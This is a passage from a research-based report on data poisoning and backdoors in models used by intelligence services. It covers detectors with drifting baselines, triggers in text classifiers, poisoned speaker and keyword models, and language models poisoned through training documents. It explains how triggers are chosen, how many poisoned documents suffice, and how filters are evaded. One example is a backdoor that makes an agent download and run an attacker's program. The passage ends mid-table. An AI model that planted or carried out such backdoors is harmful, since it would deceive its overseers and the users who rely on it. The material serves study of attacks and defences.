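An army's routine can also shift, as Egypt's did in the months before it attacked Israel in 1973. Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal, called up reservists and sent them home. In the spring, one build-up worried Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, enough that the army took costly precautions. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and no war came. On 1 October, Egypt began another large exercise near the canal. Israeli intelligence interpreted the troop movements as part of that exercise, and on 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked.

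Egypt's exercises resemble baseline shifting because each build-up that ended peacefully made the next one less alarming. They were also expensive, since Egypt had to move real soldiers and equipment. But Israel's analysts had an explanation for what they saw as well as a record of past troop numbers, and a different explanation could have led them to a different conclusion from the same numbers.

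How much the exercises contributed to the surprise is disputed. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, emphasised military intelligence's fixed belief, later known as "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft capable of striking Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. An analyst who was sure of this might have dismissed the October build-up even if it had been the first. Egypt's exercises also could not explain the Syrian forces massing near the Golan Heights, or the sudden departure of Soviet families from both countries just before the attack.

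The earlier build-ups may not all have been meant to deceive. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later described the one in the spring as part of his deception, but other accounts suggest that he considered attacking then and postponed it. The army also needed to practise crossing the canal. If an anomaly detector had counted troops near the canal, its baseline would have drifted in the same way whether or not the build-ups were meant to deceive.

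### Frozen baselines go stale

Comparing October's troop movements with a quiet month from an earlier year would have shown a large anomaly, but the same comparison would also have shown one during every previous exercise. A frozen baseline cannot drift, because no new data enter it. But it causes more false alarms as normal activity moves away from it, and many false alarms can also hide a target.

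A longer memory is a compromise that Kloft and Laskov suggest for detectors that must keep adapting. If the detector holds 1,000 points instead of 100, an attacker needs ten times as many points to move the centre one radius, but the detector also adapts to legitimate changes ten times more slowly. After a small, permanent change in someone's habits, the centre moves halfway to the new normal in about 69 observations with a memory of 100, and in about 693 with a memory of 1,000. At one observation a day, those take about ten weeks and almost two years.

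A detector whose memory keeps growing slows attackers most, but its baseline becomes increasingly out of date. Starting from 100 points, it needs 900 new observations to move 90% of the way to a new normal, while one with its memory fixed at 100 points needs about 230. Each later change takes even longer to absorb because the memory holds more data.

A detector that updates only with accepted points also handles sudden honest changes worse than gradual hostile ones. If the man in the driving example takes a job that requires a 45 km drive every evening, each drive is 35 km from his average. The detector rejects them all, so the average never moves and the alarms continue. Somebody has to decide whether the new job is genuine, then reset the baseline by hand. If he instead lengthened his drives by a fraction of a kilometre each evening, the detector would accept them and nobody would have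 to make that decision.

The service could check new observations before adding them to the baseline, but a check of one day's data would miss a shift spread over a hundred days. Comparing the updated baseline with a frozen copy would reveal the total change. In the driving example, the frozen average would still be 10 km when the updated one had reached 30 km. An analyst would know that the man's habits had changed, but still have to find out why.

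## Hidden triggers in text classifiers

A backdoor is harder to find than a shifted baseline, because it changes a model's answers only when the trigger is present. In a text classifier, which sorts messages into categories, the trigger can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style of writing.

### How a trigger gets its weight

The simplest text classifiers give each word a weight and add up the weights. In this example, the classifier labels a text "operational" if the total is above zero and "routine" if it is below.

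| Word | Weight before poisoning | Weight after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| "van" | +2 | +2 |
| "package" | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| "tonight" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "dinner" | −1 | −1 |
| "mother" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| A rare word | 0 | −5 |

A message containing "van", "package" and "tonight" scores 4, so the classifier labels it operational. After poisoning, adding a rare trigger word to the same message lowers its score to −1, and the classifier labels it routine. If no message in the service's test set contains the trigger word, the poisoning changes none of the test scores, so the measured accuracy stays the same.

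Training gives the rare word this weight because doing so corrects some errors and introduces few new ones. Suppose 20 operational messages contain the rare word and carry the wrong label, "routine". Lowering the weight of "van" could fit them, but the classifier would then misclassify hundreds of correctly labelled messages. The rare word appears only in those 20, so lowering its weight doesn't affect any other message. In practice the other weights also change a little. Neural networks don't have one fixed weight per word, but they can learn the same kind of exception.

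A classifier learns the exception more slowly from correctly labeled messages. Under the usual penalty for a two-category classifier, a message changes the weights of its words in proportion to the probability the classifier gave to the category that doesn't match its label. That probability is 0.98 for a message that scores 4 but is labeled "routine", and 0.08 for a correctly labeled message about dinner with somebody's mother, which scores −2.5. Putting the rare word in small talk would therefore change its weight only about a thirteenth as fast at first.

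### The concealed examples of 2020

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* that searching the training data for a suspected trigger phrase can miss poisoned examples. They caused a sentiment classifier to label negative sentences about a certain film as positive, using poisoned examples that never mentioned the film's title.

They took negative sentences containing the title and labelled them positive. A search program then replaced the words of the title, and some others, with words that should have a similar effect on the classifier's training. The resulting sentences were often barely English.

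The classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, further trained on 67,439 labelled sentences and phrases from film reviews. With 50 concealed examples, less than 0.1% of the training data, it misclassified 49 of 100 negative sentences about the film. When the 50 examples contained the film's title, it misclassified all 100. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

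Other tasks were harder to poison. The researchers trained a German-to-English translation model on about 160,000 sentence pairs and tried to make it mistranslate the name of a drink. With more than 30 examples containing the name, it did so every time. With 150 concealed examples, it did so just over 40% of the time, but the researchers let these examples keep one word of the English phrase and repeated some to reach 150. A service that removes duplicates would have deleted the repeats. After 150 concealed examples, a text generator produced negative comments about a phone brand in nearly 20% of samples.

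Wallace and colleagues had advantages that a surveillance target lacks. They knew the type of model they were attacking and its training data, though not its exact parameters, and they chose the labels. One of their published examples calls something a waste of time but is labeled "positive", a label an honest annotator would not have given it.

They tried three defences against the attack on the film-review classifier.

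| Defence | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Moderately fewer successful attacks | Some accuracy, with no way to tell when to stop |
| Inspect the least fluent training sentences first | Finds 18 of the 50 poisoned examples | Reading 622 of 6,970 sentences |
| Inspect the sentences the model represents most like the misclassified ones | Finds 42 of the 50 | Reading 1,555 sentences, and already knowing the trigger |

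Reading the same numbers of sentences at random would have found about 4 and 11 poisoned examples, so both searches helped. However, the better one can be used only after someone has noticed the attack and identified the phrase.

### Words, phrases, structure and style

The trigger was a film's title, a phrase that anyone might use, so the attacker did not have to alter the sentences that the classifier later got wrong. Most other studies assume that the attacker puts the trigger into those sentences, as a surveillance target could do with his own messages.

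*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which draws on several years of tests for the US intelligence community's research agency, describes a trade-off in choosing a trigger. People are more likely to notice random words than common phrases, but random words rarely set off a backdoor by accident. Common phrases are also used by people with no connection to the attacker, so if a common greeting became a trigger for "routine", the classifier would start to miss those people's operational messages as well.

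According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the first attack on text inserted a fixed sentence into 3% of the training data. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model did what the attacker wanted, was above 99% against an older type of neural network. Because inserted text is easy to spot, researchers then looked for triggers that add no text to a message. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used an uncommon sentence structure as the trigger, and *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) reports nearly 100% success with a pattern of substituted words.

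A style of writing can also be a trigger. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used software to rewrite sentences in another style, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) puts the success rate of their method above 90%. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) argues that a style, unlike added words, does not distort a sentence's meaning or look abnormal.

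Such success rates can be misleading, because rewriting a sentence may cause errors even in a model that nobody has poisoned. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) therefore subtracts the errors that a clean model makes on the same rewritten text. After this correction, the style attack had an effect of about 1% on one hate-speech dataset, too small to count as a backdoor. Kim and Lee (2026) report a similar problem with sentence structure in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. They trained a chatbot to refuse any request with a certain structure, and it refused 87% of them, but a clean version also refused 33%.

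### Filters that look for odd words

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter that removes suspicious words from a message before a classifier reads it. The filter uses perplexity, a number that rises as a language model assigns a text lower probability. It deletes each word in turn and scores the word by how far the perplexity falls. If a sentence has a perplexity of 300, and 80 without one of its words, that word scores 220. The filter then removes every word that scores above a set threshold.

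Across five attacks on three datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy by about one point. When the triggers were rare words in film reviews, the attack succeeded every time ONION missed the trigger, but only 18% of the time when ONION removed it. ONION was less effective against inserted sentences. In the same reviews, it cut their success rate from 100% to about 76%, while it cut the rate for rare words to 38%.

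*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports a much larger loss of accuracy. ONION cut the success rate of a clean-label attack on film reviews from 100% to 29%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 56%, little better than guessing between two categories. Qi and colleagues had tuned their threshold to preserve accuracy, which may explain some of the difference.

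Intercepted chat would probably be difficult for ONION to filter. The harmless words it mistakenly deleted from the film reviews were mostly rare, and the rare words in a dialect conversation include nicknames, village names and slang. An intelligence service that used the filter could lose the names its analysts most need. Using a language model trained on the same dialect would reduce these mistakes, but if the model's training data included the poisoned messages, the filter might also miss the trigger.

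ONION does even worse when no single word is out of place. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), it missed far more poisoned examples than it caught. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that, on a news dataset, triggers based on emotional style still had a success rate of at least 98% after filtering.

Other filters can find some of these triggers. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes one that replaces a sentence's meaningful words but keeps its structure. If the classifier still assigns the same label, the label probably depends on the structure. The filter identified the trigger structure in every setting the researchers tested, but it looks for a kind of trigger that the defender has already thought of.

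### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee wanted a defence that works without knowledge of the trigger. The defender poisons the training data again by adding four triggers of his own, each to 1% of the examples, and pairing them with meaningless answers. The model then tends to treat the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers as the same kind of signal. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when his own triggers appear, using 128 examples that a person can check by hand. This also weakens the model's response to the attacker's trigger.

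The tests used models that follow written instructions, not classifiers. The attack made a model give rude answers, and the table shows how often it succeeded against Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters. The last column describes how each kind of trigger would look to a reader.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Defensive poisoning | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 84% | 29% | 0.9% | Like a typing error |
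| Inserted ordinary sentence | 96% | 81% | 0.5% | Readable but off the subject |
| Sentence structure | 96% | 87% | 0% | Often awkward |
| Writing style | 84% | 54% | 0% | Fluent |

The attacks also worked on Qwen3, a newer model trained on far more text, but the rare-word attack succeeded only 49% of the time. Defensive poisoning cut the success rate of all four attacks on it to 0.5% or less. The defended versions followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 78% to 85% for the poisoned versions and 90% for an unpoisoned version.

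The defence depends heavily on the number of triggers the defender adds. On a smaller Qwen3 model, four triggers kept every attack's success rate at 0.5% or below, but with six, attacks succeeded 39% to 97% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to respond to anything unusual. They did not test a model containing several attackers' triggers, and their method would need changes for a classifier, which can output only a category. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem.

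### Which label the target needs

In most of these studies, the researchers put the triggers into the training data themselves and changed the labels, neither of which a surveillance target can do. Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of their data. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisoned and relabelled 10% of the examples outside the category the attacker wanted.

To hide a later message, the adversary needs the classifier to label it "routine". The usual published method would require him to write operational messages and fool an analyst into labelling each one routine. A clean-label attack, which uses correctly labelled examples, is much easier for him because most of his messages really are routine. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks* reports a 100% success rate for such attacks on two datasets with no defence, so accurate labelling does not rule out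 a backdoor.

The calculation with word weights showed that honest small talk has little effect on what the classifier learns about a trigger. Routine messages that look operational have more effect. A service short of time could therefore first check the correctly labelled routine messages that its previous model scored as operational, and look for a feature they share. Many of these messages will be innocent, such as those from people who were moving house.

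Clean-label poisoning fails if the service labels messages by phone number, because the classifier then learns to raise an alert for a distinctive word used in small talk from a listed phone.

A trigger can also arise by accident. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and found that models often develop them from misleading patterns in their training data. Suppose a man ends every message to his mother with the same blessing and never uses it elsewhere. The classifier may learn to label messages containing the blessing as routine. If he later uses it in a message to his uncle about a weapons delivery, the classifier may miss the message, even though nobody planned the trigger.

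### What transcription and translation remove

A trigger must still be present when the text reaches the classifier. An unusual spelling cannot survive a phone call, because the transcription software receives only the sound. Spelling correction can remove a rare word from a text message, and removing duplicates leaves fewer messages that repeat the same sentence. A trigger based on sentence structure or style is more likely to survive.

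Researchers have tested a defence that translates messages into another language and back. In *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), a round trip through Chinese reduced the success rate of rare-word triggers from 100% to 54–57%, of inserted sentences from 100% to 75–79%, and of sentence structures from 82–94% to 50–64%. A round trip through French was more effective against the clean-label attack, cutting its success rate from 100% to 42% on film reviews and 22.5% on sentence pairs, but it also lowered accuracy by about ten points on the reviews and five on the pairs.

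These results may overstate how well translation would protect an intelligence service. The round-trip translations changed messages sent to a model that had learned the trigger from untranslated text, but a service may translate both its training data and its new messages. If its software always mistranslates a rare word in the same way, the classifier can learn the mistranslation as the trigger.

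Translation can add a trigger as well as remove one. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes an attack whose trigger is the formal tone of machine-translated text, a tone that results from training translation software largely on news and Wikipedia. If a service translates every message with the same software, all the messages have this tone, so the classifier cannot use it to tell categories apart. But if the service uses software for routine messages and human linguists for important ones, it may create the trigger itself by training the classifier to treat machine-translated text as routine.

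A poisoned message must clear all of these obstacles to be useful. Suppose a service collects half of a target's messages and trains on a tenth of those. If 80% of the training messages receive the label the target needs and 60% keep the trigger, only 2.4% of what he writes is useful to him. He would have to send about 2,100 messages to place 50 examples, the number Wallace and colleagues used with far more knowledge of their model. The trigger must then survive again in the message he wants to hide. If it does so 60% of the time, even a perfect backdoor would fail to conceal 40% of these messages, and he would not know which ones.

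## Poisoned voice models: speaker identification and keyword spotting

A text classifier can process a phone call only after software transcribes it, but an intelligence service can also train models on the audio itself. A speaker model estimates whose voice is on a recording, a keyword spotter detects particular words, and a speech recogniser produces the transcript. Unit 8200 has tools that transcribe Arabic calls and search them for keywords.

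### How a model compares voices

A speaker model turns each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. As Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, explain, training adjusts the model until recordings of one person give similar vectors and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. To enrol a person, the service runs several recordings of him through the model and averages the results:

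v = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] ÷ n

where f(xᵢ) is the vector for recording xᵢ. The model attributes a new recording to him if its vector is similar enough to v. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Speaker verification checks whether two recordings come from the same person, and it works even for people whose voices were not in the training data. In speaker identification, the model instead picks one person from a fixed list of speakers, all of whom it has trained on.

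Poisoning the training data changes f, which every comparison uses. Poisoning one person's enrolment changes only his profile v, which the service can repair by enrolling him again from correct recordings. Most of the research is on poisoning the training data.

### Triggers that match many voices

Zhai and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would let an attacker pass as someone whose voice he had never heard. A single trigger usually fails because training teaches the model to represent different speakers far apart, and one sound cannot be close to all of them. The same trigger, added to every speaker's recordings, had almost no effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, it succeeded 99.5% of the time, but the model's ordinary error rate rose from 12% to 21%.

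They therefore sorted the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own quiet tone. They then played all 20 tones and counted the attack as a success if any passed. They tested this on two public collections of recordings, one of 630 people reading sentences and one of 500 people in online videos. With 15% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 45% to 63.5% of enrolments, compared with at most 4% for unpoisoned models. The attacker knew nothing about the enrolments but could add, remove or alter any training recording.

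Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* that an earlier method did not succeed on a collection of 5,994 speakers. They instead used clicking sounds as triggers, and did not need to know the model's design. In their simplest test, they added a click to 0.85% of the training segments and relabelled those segments as one person. The model then identified other speakers as that person 97.5% of the time when the click was present, while its accuracy on ordinary recordings barely changed.

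That result was for identification. When the researchers reused a model poisoned with 20 different clicks to verify people outside the training data, most success rates were below 20%. Rates exceeded 90% only for some people whose voices closely resembled a training speaker's, and such matches were rare.

*MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made a single trigger work by generating speech in a voice close to the average of many speakers. With 15% of the audio poisoned, the trigger passed as at least 70% of enrolled people on each of six models. At 1%, it still passed as more than 40% on three of the four models tested. But two of the six models accepted the trigger more than half the time before poisoning, so some of its success came from the averaged voice alone.

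The averaged voice also makes the poisoned recordings easier to find. Guo and colleagues removed the recordings closest to the dataset's average, which eliminated all 50 poisoned examples among 2,550 recordings and no genuine ones. They designed this defence against their own attack, and it might not catch a click.

All these attackers wanted to impersonate someone, for example to get into a bank account. A surveillance target more often wants the service to miss him, but a trigger that matches many voices would cause more alerts. The trigger might still help him make it seem that somebody else was on a call, but he would have to get it into recordings labelled with many other people's names.

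### Keywords and transcripts

A keyword spotter needs only a short stretch of sound. The one tested in *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Xu and colleagues, 2021) divides a one-second clip into about 100 overlapping 25-millisecond frames. Software summarises the frequencies in each frame, and a neural network uses these summaries to assign a probability to every word on its list. In the researchers' phone app, the spotter reported any word with a probability of at least 50%. A service could search a long call by repeating this clip by clip.

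Koffas and colleagues took a public collection of spoken command words, added an inaudibly high tone to some of the recordings, and changed the labels on those recordings to the word they wanted the model to output. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and it required no knowledge of the model's design. One of the three networks they tested was harder to poison than the others.

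A speech recogniser also scores short frames, but then searches for the most probable sequence of words, so an attacker has to change a whole series of scores. Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) did this in *VenoMave* with recordings of spoken digits. They altered short pieces of about 390 training recordings, amounting to 0.17% of the audio, to make the recogniser mishear one particular recording, for example an "eight" as a "nine". The attack succeeded for 26 of 30 chosen recordings. They report 80% success on a larger vocabulary, though their individual results appear to show 11 successes in 15, or 73%.

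The researchers left the labels unchanged, and listeners still heard the original words in more than 85% of the altered recordings they checked. In the main test, the attacker knew the training data and settings. The attack's success rate stayed at 80% or above when the recogniser used a different network and settings, and when the attacker had recordings from only half the training speakers or from none.

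The attack has no trigger that works on new speech, so a surveillance target would need to have the recording he wants the service to mishear before the service trains its model. Nobody says a word exactly the same way twice, and the phone line also changes the sound that the service intercepts.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used a person's natural voice as the trigger, so no prepared recording was needed. They altered Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, so that it replaced whatever the actor Judi Dench said with a fixed phrase. The phrase appeared for 90% of her recordings that were not in the training data and for only 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. With four other actors as targets, the success rate was between 50% and 68%. False activations reached about 11% among the people whose voices were closest to one actor's, so a target's relatives might also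 set off the backdoor.

A subtler version added or removed the word "not". It succeeded only 35% of the time and made the model's other transcripts noticeably worse.

Krčo and colleagues needed only two minutes of real speech from each person, which they supplemented with a cloned voice. However, they also controlled the model's fine-tuning (the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task) and wrote false transcripts for it. Only an insider or the model's supplier is likely to have that access.

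Further training on correctly transcribed speech reduced the backdoor's success on Whisper to 2.3% or less for the two voices tested, even when the new data did not include the affected person. A service that adapts a downloaded recogniser to its own intercepts might therefore remove such a backdoor without knowing it was there. Further training was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio directly. For one voice, training on one clean dataset only lowered the success rate from 51% to 46%. *SpeechGuard* (2026) reports a lack of backdoor defences designed for speech recognition, and notes that those borrowed from images and text need more testing on sound.

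### What survives a phone line

These six studies used recordings of read sentences, online videos, spoken digits and command words, not intercepted audio. Only Guo and colleagues tested their attack over a real phone call.

An ultrasonic trigger, which lies above 20 kHz, never reaches the service through an ordinary phone call. Digital audio can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. An ordinary call has 8,000 samples a second, and phone equipment filters out everything above 4 kHz. Higher-quality calls, with 16,000 samples a second, carry nothing above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs a sampling rate above 40 kHz and that a filter could defeat it. *PBSM* (2022) and *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) make similar objections to ultrasonic triggers. Some microphones can convert specially prepared ultrasound into lower frequencies, but Koffas and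 colleagues did not use that effect.

A microphone that an intelligence service hides in a room might record ultrasound. But when Koffas and colleagues played their ultrasonic tone aloud, it activated the backdoor only if nobody was speaking over it. When they played the tone from a laptop, it worked reliably only if the phone was right beside the laptop.

| Trigger | Success without a phone line or room | Closest test to a phone call | Success in that test |
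|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | Close to 100% | Home cinema speakers playing to a phone | Above 80% within a metre, in silence |
| Speech in an averaged voice | At least 70% | Real phone call | 60% to 80% |
| One person's own voice | 90% | Filter that keeps only 300–3,400 Hz | 53% |
| No trigger, one chosen recording | 87% | Simulated rooms with echoes | 33% to 73% |
| Click | 97% | None | Not tested |
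| Set of quiet tones | 45% to 63.5% | None | Not tested |

The range for the real phone call reflects an inconsistency in *MASTERKEY*, which reports 80% success on all six models in one passage and an average of over 60% in another. For this test, Guo and colleagues had prepared the poisoned recordings to sound as if they had passed through a phone line, and the attack was much less effective without that preparation. Phones are designed to carry speech, so a trigger that resembles speech is more likely to survive the call than an unusual noise.

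The 53% for a person's own voice is an average over three trained models, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. A spread that wide is possible only if the attack almost always failed on one model and almost always worked on another. An attacker who could not test the finished model would not know which kind he had produced. The filter also reproduced only part of what a phone line does to sound. Moderate background noise and echo reduced the average less, to 81% and 84% respectively.

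Mobile networks also compress speech using methods designed for the human voice, which can distort clicks and tones, and many phones suppress steady background noise. Of the tests, only Guo and colleagues' phone call included these effects. Intercepted recordings may also contain both callers on one track. If they talk at the same time, the vector describes a mixture of two voices, which weakens a trigger but also makes ordinary speaker identification harder.

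A phone line can also create a trigger by accident. If every training recording of one man comes from a phone that clicks, the model may learn to recognise the click instead of his voice. It could then attribute other people's calls to him when they use the same phone, or miss his calls when he buys a new one.

### When a phone number supplies the voice label

When someone borrows a phone, his voice can be mislabelled as well as his metadata. If a service enrols a man using five calls from his number, and his brother made some of them, the averaged voice vector mixes both voices. The table assumes that all recordings of one brother give the same vector, that the two brothers' vectors have a similarity of 0.6, and that the model accepts a match above 0.75, the threshold Guo and colleagues used.

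| Calls made by the brother | Profile's similarity to the man | Profile's similarity to his brother | Whom the model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | The man |
| 1 of 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | The man |
| 2 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Both |
| 3 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Both |
| 4 of 5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | The brother |

If two calls are wrong, most of the labels are still correct, but the service would attribute the brother's calls to the man, whichever phone the brother used. If four are wrong, it would no longer recognise the man himself. The same errors can occur when nobody lends a phone, if the software fails to separate the two sides of a call and enrols the person at the other end.

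The service can find many of these mistakes by comparing the calls with one another before averaging them. If the brother made two of five calls, the four pairs with the same speaker score 1 and the six mixed pairs score 0.6, so the calls fall into two groups. Real recordings of one person vary with noise, illness and the handset, so one low score proves little, but a split that persists over dozens of calls is good evidence that two people use the phone.

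The comparison does not show which of them is the man the service wants. He may have lent his phone to his brother for most of the month, in which case the larger group is the wrong one. To settle this, the service needs a recording whose speaker it has identified without relying on the phone number, such as a video in which he appears.

The comparison also depends on the model that produces the vectors. If the service trained that model on the same calls, with both brothers labeled as one person, the model has learned to give them similar vectors, and the comparison may miss the mistake. A second model trained on speech from other sources would be more likely to tell the brothers apart.

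A target could cause this kind of error deliberately by having somebody else make calls from his phone, but only before the service has other recordings of his voice.

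## Language models trained on captured documents

When soldiers raid a house and take its computers, an intelligence service gets letters, accounts and drafts that may never have crossed a monitored phone line. A language model trained on them could learn a group's vocabulary and answer questions about its members. A target who expected a raid could write as many misleading files as he had time for, because a file, unlike an intercepted message, doesn't need a recipient. The number he would need depends on whether a larger training set dilutes their effect. In earlier experiments on language models, researchers mostly assumed that it does, and fixed the poisoned share of the data instead of the number of documents.

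### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

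Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the model's answers by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

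The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, which gives a contamination rate of

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the smallest model. That rate was nearly 22 times the rate for the larger model, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

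This makes a very large collection look less safe. In the 100-billion-word corpus that Unit 8200 reportedly assembled, 420,000 words would be about 0.0004%. A person writing 5,000 words a day would produce that many in 84 days, although his messages would have to contain a great deal of gibberish.

Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German when a trigger appeared. At contamination rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack succeeded at similar rates once the models had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into a single training step made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this directly.

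### Fine-tuning and later clean training

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. They fitted a formula to the results:

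attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Under the formula, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A setting that controls how far each example moves the model had a much larger effect than dataset size. The number of poisoned examples needed in a dataset of 1,000 ranged from 20 to 90 across the values they tried.

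Training on clean text afterwards slowly weakened the German backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning removed a backdoor more effectively. When all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed, the attack's success rate against Llama fell almost to zero.

Training the poisoned models directly against the planted behaviour took far fewer examples. When the researchers trained them to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. An intelligence service could not have written these examples without knowing what the planted behaviour was.

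### Planting a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more exact behavior, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands) downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever a trigger appears. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1%. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, first training it on worked examples, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for completing tasks correctly.

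One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name inside a file path, which could appear in a user's own request. The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 prompts, 32 times each, and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the command appeared at least once.

Some of the poisoned documents showed the behaviour in sample conversations between a user and an agent. The rest stated in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that the trigger called for the command.

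| Parameters | File path, plain statements | File path, demonstrations | Rare string, plain statements | Rare string, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

These figures are averages of three training runs, which differed widely. With the file path and plain statements, the success rate at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

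Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that does similar work all day, but the single-attempt rate is more relevant to an analyst who asks a question once. At 4 billion parameters, that rate was 50.9% for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string. If each attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the rare string must have worked repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

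The file-path backdoor worked almost as often on paths that were not in the poisoned documents as on those that were, so the model had apparently learned the general pattern. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and the finished agents almost never issued the command without a trigger.

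The effect fell sharply at lower contamination rates. Hu and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model at each rate, using plain statements and the rare string. Success over 32 attempts was 20.0% at a contamination rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest rate still meant 2,500 documents. With 250 documents, the number that had worked for gibberish, the command appeared in none of five further runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers.

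### Why 250 documents worked for gibberish but not for a command

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a given behaviour hardly grows with the size of the dataset. The number can still be much higher for one behaviour than for another, and they left open whether it rises with the behaviour's complexity. Any nonsense counts as gibberish, but the agent had to reproduce a particular web address inside a working command.

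The number of poisoned examples needed also varied widely in other fine-tuning experiments. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to make a 4-billion-parameter model use a software tool without being asked. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers small add-ons that adapt a finished model. There, 23 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer did so in a 7-billion-parameter model.

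| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Training | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Writing gibberish | From scratch | 100 failed, 250 succeeded |
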